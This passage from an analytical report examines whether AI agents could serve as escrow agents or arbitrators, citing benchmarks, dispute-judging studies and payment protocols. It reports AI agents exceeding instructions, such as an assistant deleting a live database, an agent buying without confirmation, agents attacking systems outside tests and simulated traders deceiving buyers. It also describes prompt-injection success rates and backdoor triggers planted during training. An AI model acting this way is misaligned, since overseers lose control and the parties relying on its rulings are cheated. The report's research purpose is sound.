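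Tests cover only the cases testers think to try. A dishonest developer could train a model to rule fairly except when a delivery note contains a certain phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would find nothing wrong, and the fingerprint would match because the tampered model was the published one. Proofs of training might eventually show that a model came from an agreed procedure. *zkLLMPoT* estimates how long these proofs would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights by timing the separate operations and adding up the times. But an honestly trained model can still misread its instructions or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

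## Does a language model follow a stated policy reliably enough?

Even if the buyer and seller have confirmed that the agreed model is deciding their case with the agreed instructions, it may pay the wrong party. It could make a mistake, such as overlooking the courier's record, or interpret the same clause differently in two similar cases. The seller could manipulate it with a line hidden in the delivery papers. The model could also have learned unintended aims in training and act on those instead of the policy.

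### Mistakes

Many tests of policy-following descend from τ-bench, a benchmark from the customer-service company Sierra. An AI agent plays a service representative for an airline or a shop, with a written company policy and tools for changing bookings or issuing refunds. Another model plays the customer. The agent passes if the company's records are correct at the end. Researchers also repeat each task and measure how often every attempt succeeds, because each customer cares about their own case.

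The best models now regularly pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single try, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Sierra's harder test, released in March 2026, simulates a bank with 698 internal documents. The average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten actions. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. As of the start of December, the highest single-try score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max.

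If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance on every task, it would pass all four tries only 2% of the time. It actually does so 20.6% of the time, which means it gets some tasks right almost every time and others almost never. An escrow firm could therefore find out beforehand which disputes its agent handles well and accept only those. An escrow policy would also be far shorter than 698 documents, so the airline and retail scores are probably a better guide. But a firm whose agent mishandled even one dispute in ten would soon lose its customers.

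In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times per task on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and a test of general assistants. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but models that could solve a task still often failed it on another run. In the customer-service tasks, the most common policy violation was a wrong charge or refund, and an escrow agent must get payments right. The newest models violated policy much less often than older models.

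An agent can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated services such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. For example, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly without telling the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. The seven models did not include the strongest of the time. The 14% is also approximate, because the AI grader agreed with a human expert on only 88% of a sample. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents made payments without matching approval.

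Procedure matters in escrow because the losing side sees little besides the procedure. If the agent pays an honest seller without first hearing the buyer's objection, the ruling is correct, but the buyer cannot tell it from a bribed one.

### The same clause, read two ways

"Pay the seller unless the buyer objects within thirty days" means the same as "if the buyer does not object within thirty days, pay the seller". In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote twelve rules for counselling conversations, each in several such equivalent forms in Korean and English, and had six inexpensive models apply them. A model changed its verdict between two equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases. One rule, in effect, forbade the counsellor to finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but judged the rule broken.

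Stronger models changed their verdicts less often. On short invented cases, Claude Opus 5.5 did so at most 3.5% of the time, although almost a tenth of its answers in the study were missing. Claude also wrote the test materials, which may have given Claude models an advantage.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each question nine ways. One dispute was whether a navigation system damaged in a crash counts as a car "accessory". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer every time. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, and none of the models was more advanced than GPT-4, so current models should do better. But the paper's warning about "prompt shopping" still applies. Someone with a stake in the outcome can keep rephrasing the question until the answer suits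 them. Fixing the agent's instructions in advance stops the escrow firm from doing this, but the buyer and seller still word their own submissions.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answered 30 contract questions twelve times each under slightly different conditions. It was right all twelve times on 16 questions and gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on four.

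One likely reason models depart from a stated policy is that they rely on what contracts usually say. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models could often name the winner of a contract dispute even when the researchers had hidden the clause that decided it. This habit could hurt parties whose terms are unusual. Even if an escrow policy says a parcel counts as delivered only once the buyer signs for it in person, the agent may accept one that the courier left with a neighbour.

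### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose an agent handles each case correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 100 cases right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of getting all 100 right, it would need to handle each case correctly with a probability of about 0.999.

An agent that misreads a clause repeats the error whenever the clause comes up, so these errors are not independent. It may, for example, handle hundreds of other cases correctly but fail every buyer whose parcel was delivered to a neighbour.

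Still, the trade can survive a fair number of random errors. If the agent picks the wrong party 1% of the time, a seller who delivers earns 39 on average instead of 40, and one who sends nothing earns 1 instead of 0. Delivering earns more until the error rate reaches 20%. Customers would probably leave well before that, since people in the German and Romanian experiments gave much less to a fund that wasted their money.

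### Failures that a dishonest party can trigger

The calculation changes if the seller knows a line of text that makes the agent pay. The agent's average error rate may still be 1%, because hardly anyone uses that line, but for this seller it is 100%. The seller now earns 100 by sending nothing and 40 by delivering. The same line should work against every buyer until somebody notices, because every copy of the agent has the same weakness. A buyer who finds a line that always produces a refund can keep both the goods and the money.

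Such attacks succeed more often when the attacker puts in more effort. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents that read web pages. Planted text that the attacker never revised succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task and revise the text in response to what the agent did, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. It was easier to change an agent's answers than its actions, with success rates of 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5. The 41% figure is more relevant to escrow, because a ruling is an answer.

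In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attackers tried to push agents towards a wrong result on the task they were already doing. On one set of tasks, they succeeded within three tries in 7.5% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 32% against GPT-5.6 Sol. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

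There is less evidence on AI systems that judge submitted documents, but the results look worse. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), planted text succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials on industrial documents, and in 63% of the procurement trials. In *LongPIBench* (2026), it worked every time against an AI reviewer of papers, although the reviewer used a small model from 2024.

Some frauds need no planted text. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a model played dishonest callers to a bank whose AI agent had the written rules. Four agents stopped between 49% and 65% of 107 attempts. They did worst against callers moving money for criminals, stopping at most two of nine. In some scenarios, the caller first let slip that the money belonged to someone else, then asked for a transfer that would otherwise have been fine. These are early results from one run per scenario. The test included no honest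 customers, so it's unclear how many the agents would have turned away.

The checks in the last section are easiest when the model and its instructions are public, but this also lets a dishonest seller run the same agent privately, revise the delivery papers until the agent pays, and submit only the version that works. Planning should therefore use the success rates of attackers who adapt.

The seller could be required to post a deposit and lose it when the agent finds no delivery. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the seller gains 100 when it succeeds and loses the deposit when it fails, so the deposit has to be at least 100*s*/(1 − *s*) to remove the expected profit. For *s*, the table uses the highest rate from the competition and the rates for attackers who adapt against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

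| Chance that the fraud succeeds | Average gain with no deposit | Deposit needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 8.5% | 8.5 | 9 |
| 31% | 31 | 45 |
| 65% | 65 | 186 |

At 31%, the deposit is already more than the 40 an honest seller earns from the trade. At 65%, it is almost twice the price of the goods, and few honest sellers would put up that much.

### Aims of its own

In 2026, the evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute each investigated tests in which AI agents had attacked real systems outside the test. Rabanser and colleagues mention two earlier cases of agents breaking their instructions. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such an agent made a mistake or pursued some other aim, so the safest course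 for the buyer and seller is to limit what it can do.

### Safeguards around the model

The easiest safeguard is to write simpler rules. With Han and Kim's English rules, agreement between models from different companies on the short invented cases was 0.89 for plain positive rules and between 0.73 and 0.78 for rules with negatives, conditions or exceptions. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Asking the models to give reasons before the verdict also raised agreement, from 0.71 to 0.78 in one comparison. An escrow firm could write each clause in two equivalent forms and send a case to a person whenever the verdicts differ, since one of them must be wrong.

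Ciliberto and colleagues point out that written rules, however simple, can't force an agent to obey them. Their Airlock uses proof checks to enforce limits from outside the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a lighter method, in which a language model turns the written policy into fixed rules once, in advance, and an ordinary program then checks every action the agent proposes against those rules.

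They tested this gate with a small open model on τ-bench's successor. Without the gate, 66% of the agent's changes to airline records broke the policy, mostly because the customer had not confirmed them. The gate cut that to 2.6%, and in retail it cut the rate from 31% to 7%. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed on all five tries rose from 20% to 32%, apparently because it could make a new plan after a refusal, though the sample was too small to be sure of the gain. Retail success barely changed. In simulated banking, prompt injections succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it.

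The banking rule allowed payments only to accounts the customer had named or paid before. It also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79% to 71%. Some rules went wrong in the conversion. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked even the lookup needed to authenticate the user, so the agent could take no action at all. Without automatic checks to catch such errors, 8 of 14 airline rules could not have worked.

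A gate also does little to prevent errors of judgement. It can ensure that the 100 goes only to the buyer or the seller, but it cannot determine whether the machine in the photographs is shoddy.

Several models could vote on that question. If three models each err 1% of the time, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong together in only 0.03% of cases, and the chance of getting 100 cases in a row right rises from 37% to 97%. Asking one model repeatedly helps much less. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong when the answer depended on a document's own definitions of terms. Taking the majority of ten further answers corrected only 38% of those errors.

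Different models also share errors. On one contract question in *Generative Gap Filling*, 81 of 84 runs gave the same wrong answer and the other three gave another wrong one. Using models from different companies may not help much, since Han and Kim found that models from the same company agreed about as often as models from different ones. A vote helps against a dishonest seller because one set of documents has to fool several models at once. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers beat all seven agents on 28% of tasks, but they could tailor the text to each agent. The studies measured how much the models' failures overlap but did not test how much a mixed panel would help.

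That leaves an appeal to a person. Suppose that a seller's fraud fools the agent 31% of the time, every cheated buyer appeals, and the person reverses nine wrong rulings in ten. The fraud then succeeds 3.1% of the time, and a seller who sends nothing earns about 3 on average instead of 31. The agent could also refer doubtful cases to a person itself, but only if it recognises them. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service tasks, but not in general assistant tasks. The buyer knows whether the machine arrived, so the buyer should be able to appeal even when the agent has no doubts.

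The person who hears the appeal needs the evidence as well as the agent's reasons, because the agent can describe the facts correctly and still give the wrong verdict, as in Han and Kim's example. That person can also take bribes, so the parties would want to limit what an appeal can change. The agent also has to wait a few days between ruling and paying, so that the money is still there when the buyer complains.

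## Could an AI agent do the work of an escrow agent?

An agent can wait a few days before paying only because someone is holding the money in the meantime. An escrow agent both holds the money and decides who gets it. The trade from the first section would go through five steps.

1. Deposit: the buyer pays the 100 to the escrow agent, who tells the seller that the money is there.
2. Delivery: the seller ships the machine, knowing that the buyer can't simply take the money back.
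3. Check: the buyer, or someone else, compares what arrived with the order.
4. Release or refund: the agent pays the seller if the machine passes and otherwise returns the 100. A deadline decides what happens if nobody acts.
5. Dispute: if the buyer and seller disagree about the machine, the agent looks at evidence from both and rules.

### How escrow got Taobao trading

China's Alibaba opened Taobao, an online marketplace, in May 2003, but at first it had few sales. Most customers wouldn't pay before they received the goods, according to TechNode (2018), and sellers wouldn't ship until somebody had paid, according to Harvard's *Alipay*. Few people had credit cards. Taobao's team responded with Alipay, which KrASIA dates to December 2004. Alipay held the buyer's payment until the order arrived. PayPal, by contrast, passed the money to the merchant as soon as the buyer ordered, according to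 O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market*. By the end of 2012 Alipay had more than 800 million registered users, according to CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people.

Incomes and internet access were also rising, so it is hard to say how much of that growth escrow caused. But people had already come to the site and failed to trade, so the order of payment was evidently a large part of the problem.

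Taobao's buyers distrusted sellers they couldn't see, but they were willing to trust Alibaba and its partner banks. China also has one of the highest shares of people in the World Values Survey who say most people can be trusted, although the latest figure comes from more than a decade after Alipay began. Alipay is therefore weaker evidence about places where people would also distrust the escrow company.

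### Holding the money and judging the goods

An AI agent doesn't remove the need for someone or something to hold the money. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so an escrow bank account would belong to a person or a company. A smart contract could hold the money instead, or a sealed program like the Airlock, which held the travel agency's fee. In any of these cases, someone may control the account, contract or program and be able to steal the money. A later section discusses this problem.

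AI could take over the judging part of an escrow agent's work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a smart contract that controls the payment and an AI judge that compares the finished work with the terms and returns a pass or a fail. *The Agent Economy* (2026) relies on the contract alone. It argues that AI agents cannot be sued, so the code should act as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". Its example is a computing job that comes with a cryptographic proof of completion. A machine shipped in a crate comes with no such proof, so that sale still needs a judge.

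### How accurate the judge has to be

Let *a* be the chance that the agent refuses to pay a seller who delivered, and *b* the chance that it pays one who did not. A seller who delivers spends 60 and expects to receive 100(1 − *a*). One who sends nothing expects 100*b*. Delivering is at least as profitable when

100(1 − *a*) − 60 ≥ 100*b*,

which means that *a* + *b* must not exceed 0.4. The 20% limit in the last section is the case in which both errors are equally common. An agent that gets 10% of each kind of case wrong is well inside the limit, although an honest seller then earns 30 instead of 40.

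Buyers can tolerate errors too. If *b* is 5%, a dishonest seller costs the buyer 5 on average instead of 100. Buying is then worthwhile if the buyer thinks there is at least about an 11% chance (5/45) that the seller is honest, compared with 71% without escrow.

The limit on *a* + *b* is 1 minus the share of the price that the seller saves by cheating, so it varies a lot between trades. In the table, the price is always 100, and *b* is the chance that the agent pays the seller despite the cheating described.

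| How the seller cheats | Saving | Largest *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing instead of goods that cost 90 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Sends nothing instead of the machine that costs 60 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Sends a shoddy machine that costs 30 instead | 30 | 0.70 |
| Sends nothing instead of a report that software writes for 5 | 5 | 0.95 |

An AI escrow agent needs to judge far more accurately for a shop with thin margins than for someone selling digital work. It has more room for error when goods are shoddy than when they are missing, but it will also make more errors about shoddy goods, because a shoddy machine looks much like a good one.

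These limits apply only to sellers who have something to deliver. Someone with no machine can advertise one and earn 100*b*, a profit whenever *b* is above zero. Only a deposit or the threat of punishment keeps such people out.

The limits also assume that errors are random. A seller who can forge the courier's record has a much higher *b* than the average seller. Persistent attackers using planted text succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% of the time against GPT-5.5. If forgeries worked 31% of the time, *a* would have to stay below 9%. If they worked 65% of the time, the scheme would fail even if the agent never wronged an honest seller.

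Suppose the seller also puts down a deposit *D* and loses it whenever the agent finds no delivery. The limit on *a* + *b* rises to 1 − 60/(100 + *D*), so a deposit of 100 raises it to 0.7. No deposit is large enough once *a* + *b* reaches 1, because the agent then pays sellers who cheat as often as sellers who deliver.

### Faked evidence

Most of the recent reports of faked evidence concern buyers, who raise *a*. China Daily (2025) reports that a buyer in China claimed a delivery of live crabs had arrived dead and sent photographs and videos. The seller refunded 195 yuan, then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the photographs and the videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI and detained them for eight days. Modern Retail's *Brands are battling a surge of AI-driven return fraud* (2026) describes a customer who sent an American bedding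 company pictures of torn sheets. The company's chief executive noticed that the tear didn't look like frayed cotton and that one picture had an AI watermark.

Both fakes were carelessly made. An AI agent could count crabs and look for watermarks in every claim's images, but a careful forger would leave fewer signs. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that fake pictures of damage are undermining automated moderation on sites including Vinted and Amazon. Taobao and its sister site Tmall now offer merchants an AI model that flags suspicious images, according to OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026).

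Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these frauds. The most widely quoted figures come from Forter, which sells fraud prevention and benefits from alarm about fraud. Forter calls AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of returns abuse, according to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026). Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports that Forter also says it stopped an $800,000 fraud in which a ring used AI-generated pictures of damage to collect instant refunds while keeping the goods.

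Much depends on whether a refunded buyer keeps the goods. If one buyer in five sends a fake and half the fakes succeed, *a* rises by ten percentage points, and the seller loses a machine each time a fake succeeds. If a refunded buyer instead has to send the machine back, and the seller can recover the 60 by reselling it, delivering is worth 40(1 − *a*) to the seller. With *b* at 10%, the seller then does better to deliver until *a* reaches 75%, compared with 30% when the buyer keeps the machine.

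Returns aren't practical for all goods. Practical Ecommerce explains that merchants often refund cheap or perishable goods without asking for them back, because shipping and inspection would cost more than the goods are worth. A dishonest buyer can also return an empty box, so the agent would have to judge the contents of the return parcel too.

A seller can cheat without falsifying any documents. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an eBay seller who mailed empty packages. A courier's record of such a delivery would be accurate, and an AI agent that relied on it would release the payment. If the courier also weighed each parcel, the agent would have evidence that came from neither the buyer nor the seller. The weight would reveal an empty package, but not one filled with bricks to match the expected weight.

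### Payment and escrow for AI agents

x402, the most widely used payment protocol for AI agents, has no escrow. An agent requests a paid service, receives a price and signs a payment, which a company called a facilitator submits to a blockchain. This suits purchases small enough that the buyer can afford to lose the money.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, measured its use on Base, a low-cost blockchain built on Ethereum. Over the 280 days to June 2026, it carried 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Of these payments, 21% were fictitious, with the money going to the payer's own account or around a closed loop. Another 64% were between linked accounts. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identifiable service, and at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade.

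For jobs where the client has more to lose, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for an escrow contract on Ethereum, published in February. The client creates a job and names an evaluator and a deadline. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into the contract. After the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can approve it, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. The evaluator can be an AI agent, another program or even the client.

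Several details of this design would affect *a* and *b*:

- If the deadline passes before the evaluator rules, anyone can trigger a refund, even though the provider has submitted the work. An evaluator that a safety filter blocked, as happened in Glass's game, would cost an honest provider the whole payment.
- The client names the evaluator, and may choose one that tends to reject.
- In the sample code, the evaluator collects its fee only when it approves the work. With a fee of 5%, approving a job worth 100 earns it 5 and rejecting the job earns nothing.
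- The sample code lets an administrator replace the contract's rules. The administrator can also raise the platform's fee until it takes the provider's whole payment, including on jobs already under way.

Crapis and colleagues themselves warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that its decisions can't be appealed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes four ways to corrupt the evaluation. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or get a transaction processed before the one that assigns an evaluator and insert a different evaluator.

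Participants in the public *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggest choosing the evaluator partly at random and making it post a stake that it loses for bad rulings. They note that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. In the machine trade, a bribe can be worth up to 60, so an evaluator with 100 open trades would need a stake of at least 6,000, even if every bad ruling were detected.

Crapis and colleagues also suggest relying on reputation and point to ERC-8004, a system that lets clients rate agents on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the system on three blockchains and found that between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups. A fake rating typically cost less than six cents. The system averages scores and barely limits their size, so one fake rating could reduce the score of an agent with 1,552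 near-perfect ratings to zero. Because ratings are so easy to manipulate, an evaluator has little reputation to lose by judging dishonestly.

Some escrow systems are already operating. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a service on Base, holds clients' payments in one shared contract and lets an evaluator check the work before the contract pays. Among more than 150,000 ratings, Xiong and colleagues found only 669 on Base that cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into this contract. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread welcomed one project as the first live use of the standard that the group knew of.

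### Agents that trade for people

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models trade their belongings for them, according to NDTV. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes four parallel versions of the market, one of which led to real exchanges, with nobody approving the deals. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, PYMNTS reports. Because the buyers and sellers were colleagues who could find each other afterward, the experiment couldn't show whether strangers would need escrow.

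Wang and colleagues tested agents in a less friendly setting, simulated second-hand markets in which 100 AI agents bought and sold for imaginary owners for 30 days. They then copied each market and, in each copy, had one of five models run the same 20 traders for another week. A sale counted as complete when the agents on both sides confirmed it. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed sales were completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When the researchers told the tested agents to exploit other traders, the share was 33.4%, and for GPT-5.4 it was 55.5%. The agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling things they had never had.

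An escrow contract that paid whenever the buyer confirmed would have paid for all of those sales. This weakens an earlier section's proposal to let the code pay on the buyer's confirmation and call in a judge only for objections. That works when a person opens the box, but an AI buyer may confirm without any evidence. Some agents in the simulation tried to confirm before the delivery date. The simulation probably overstates the problem, because buyers had no way to inspect goods that came by post.

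### Cost and recourse

Moving the money costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for all 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. Judging disputes is the expensive part when people do it, because half an hour of someone's time may cost more than the goods. An AI agent could make escrow affordable for trades too small to justify a person's time.

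For large shipments, a bank can issue a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once they present agreed documents. The bank checks the documents but not the goods, so forgeries can fool it too. However, the bank is an identifiable business with its own money, and a customer can sue it. A marketplace escrow service offers similar recourse. Alipay's services agreement, for example, names a registered Singapore company as the other party. Under *ERC-8183*, by contrast, the losing side has nobody to complain to.

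*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes adding insurance to this kind of escrow. The client pays a premium to an underwriter, who can require the agent doing the work to post collateral. The underwriter would have to decide whether the work had failed, so the client would still depend on someone's judgment.

Recourse also requires knowing who the other side is. The crab seller got the refund back because the police could find the buyer. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its driver, and keeping the identity hidden unless an authorised party needs it. They also propose ways to undo an agent's actions. In escrow, any reversal should happen before the seller is paid, because a seller whose payment can be reversed later has to trust the buyer again.

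Few people would sue over 100 dollars, so for a small trade outside any marketplace, the realistic alternative to an AI escrow agent is often no escrow. An agent whose rulings cannot be appealed could still be an improvement there, provided both sides know this before they pay.

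## Could an AI agent do the work of an arbitrator?

The hardest part of an escrow agent's job is settling disputes, which requires hearing both sides and choosing between them. An arbitrator does only this, and the arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds both parties.

Four things make an arbitrator's decision binding. Both sides agreed to accept it, usually in a clause of their contract. Each had a fair chance to make its case and answer the other's. The arbitrator had no stake in the result. If the loser refuses to pay, a court will force payment, or somebody who already holds the money will hand it over to the winner.

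An AI arbitrator could do much of the work of a hearing, because it can read everything both sides send at very little cost. It has no family ties to the parties, although the people who run it might. But it can't consent to arbitration on the parties' behalf or seize a bank account to enforce its decision.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a century-old nonprofit, opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need only documents and no witnesses. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers trained it on the AAA's own construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples. Akin's *International Arbitration* puts the number of awards at more than 1,500.

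The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and from its website:

1. The claimant files and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and any case that the contract already commits to AAA arbitration goes through the ordinary procedure.
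2. The claimant, the respondent and then the claimant again send arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round.
3. The software summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and the parties correct the summaries.
4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. A party who suspects bias can object and get a replacement.
5. The software analyses the main issues, takes comments from the human arbitrator and drafts an award with brief reasons.
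6. The human approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the end of the parties' review.

After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and arithmetical slips, and either side can ask a court to enter judgment on the award.

The parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. A losing builder therefore can't tell whether the human overruled the software or signed its draft without reading it. The secrecy also protects a bribed arbitrator, who can rewrite an honest draft without leaving a trace the parties could find. Publishing the draft with the award would expose both problems, but any loser whose draft was favourable could then use it to challenge the award in court.

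The AAA is the controller here. It alone interprets the rules, and parties who use them agree that neither it nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case. But the AAA does meet one of the first section's conditions, because the rules in force when a case is filed govern that case to the end.

The AI arbitrator has almost no caseload to judge it by. It had one case in February 2026, according to *The surprising case for AI judges*, The Verge's interview with the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A reversal rate would mean little with so few cases. Consent is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a party that owes money usually gains from delay and has no reason to choose the faster process. Builders would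 have to agree in their contracts to use the AI arbitrator, before a dispute arose.

The advertised savings are also uncertain. The AAA claims, based on what it calls early results, that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Quinn Emanuel repeats much the same figures but reports that there were no awards yet, so they probably come from tests. Akin projects 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. If both sides used all the time allowed, the response, the three rounds and the award would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the parties' review of the summaries.

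The service costs $2,500 a claim, too much for a trade worth $100. Much of that price pays for the human, who is there for legal reasons as well as for accuracy.

### Language models as judges

The clearest evidence of how well a model would decide disputes by itself comes from experiments that give it a case real judges have already decided. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

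The researchers varied the court, the location of the accident, and which person was more sympathetic. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the design treats as the state where both people live. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. Either the woman or the driver was made more sympathetic, for example by being a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

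GPT-5 picked the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for one party had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The judges seem to have disliked the cap itself. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. When South Dakota's test led to the cap and the injured woman was the sympathetic party, 18% of judges applied it, though only a handful of judges saw each version.

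In an earlier experiment with a war crimes appeal, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, as law students had done, while 31 federal judges did roughly the opposite. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time and the judges 40% of the time. When precedent went against the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it somewhat more often than the students did. That difference was not statistically significant, but a tendency to uphold convictions would matter if one AI heard appeals from another, because the appeal would mostly confirm the first ruling.

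These results are encouraging, but they test a narrow skill. In the car case a judge had already found the facts, and only the law was in question. The quarrel over the machine is mostly about facts, and each side has a reason to forge evidence. The 200 runs also came from a single model, so they show that it is consistent but not how a range of AI judges would behave. Older models were far less consistent. In a 2025 test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which Posner and Saran cite, some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the legal disputes. The newest reasoning models do much better, and Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time in the car case.

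It is harder to tell whether strictness is a virtue. Posner and Saran doubt that every judge who departed from the "correct" answer made a mistake, since South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion. Legal realists have long argued that judges improve the law by departing from it when it leads to injustice. If a contract gives the buyer thirty days to object and the buyer spends all thirty in hospital, a strict arbitrator would order payment to the seller, while a humane one might allow the late objection.

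People who trust judges may want a humane one, but people who don't can't tell whether a lenient ruling came from mercy or a bribe, so they value a predictable ruling more. The parties can get some mercy and some predictability by writing an exception for illness into the contract, though no contract can cover every exception.

### Must an arbitrator be a human being?

In August 2025 an arbitrator in Quebec ended a dispute between a care provider and a public health authority by ruling that the claim had missed the contract's deadlines. The provider and its trade association went to court, and on 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award (*Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award*, 2026). The judge found that the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist, apparently invented by an AI tool, and that they were central to the reasoning. According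 to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an award that AI drafted.

The court objected to the process. The parties had chosen a person to decide, and in the court's view that person had passed part of the job to software without checking the result. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court did not treat using AI as a ground for annulment in itself. The law firm BLG (2026) sums up the standard as "AI may assist, but must never replace, the decision-maker". Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* (2026) explains that the court also rejected a separate argument that the award broke a rule of public policy, because an arbitrator's mistake of law is not a ground for annulment.

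American courts might have let the same award stand. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can overturn an award only on a few grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave. Law professor David Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without ruling on that accusation, partly because the sum at stake was below the $75,000 minimum for such suits. Courts may therefore take longest to set a clear rule for small disputes, where AI saves the most.

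An award made without a human arbitrator has even weaker legal support. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, told Bloomberg that its enforceability under the Act would be questionable, though she noted that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and the parties might have agreed to an AI arbitrator. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly.

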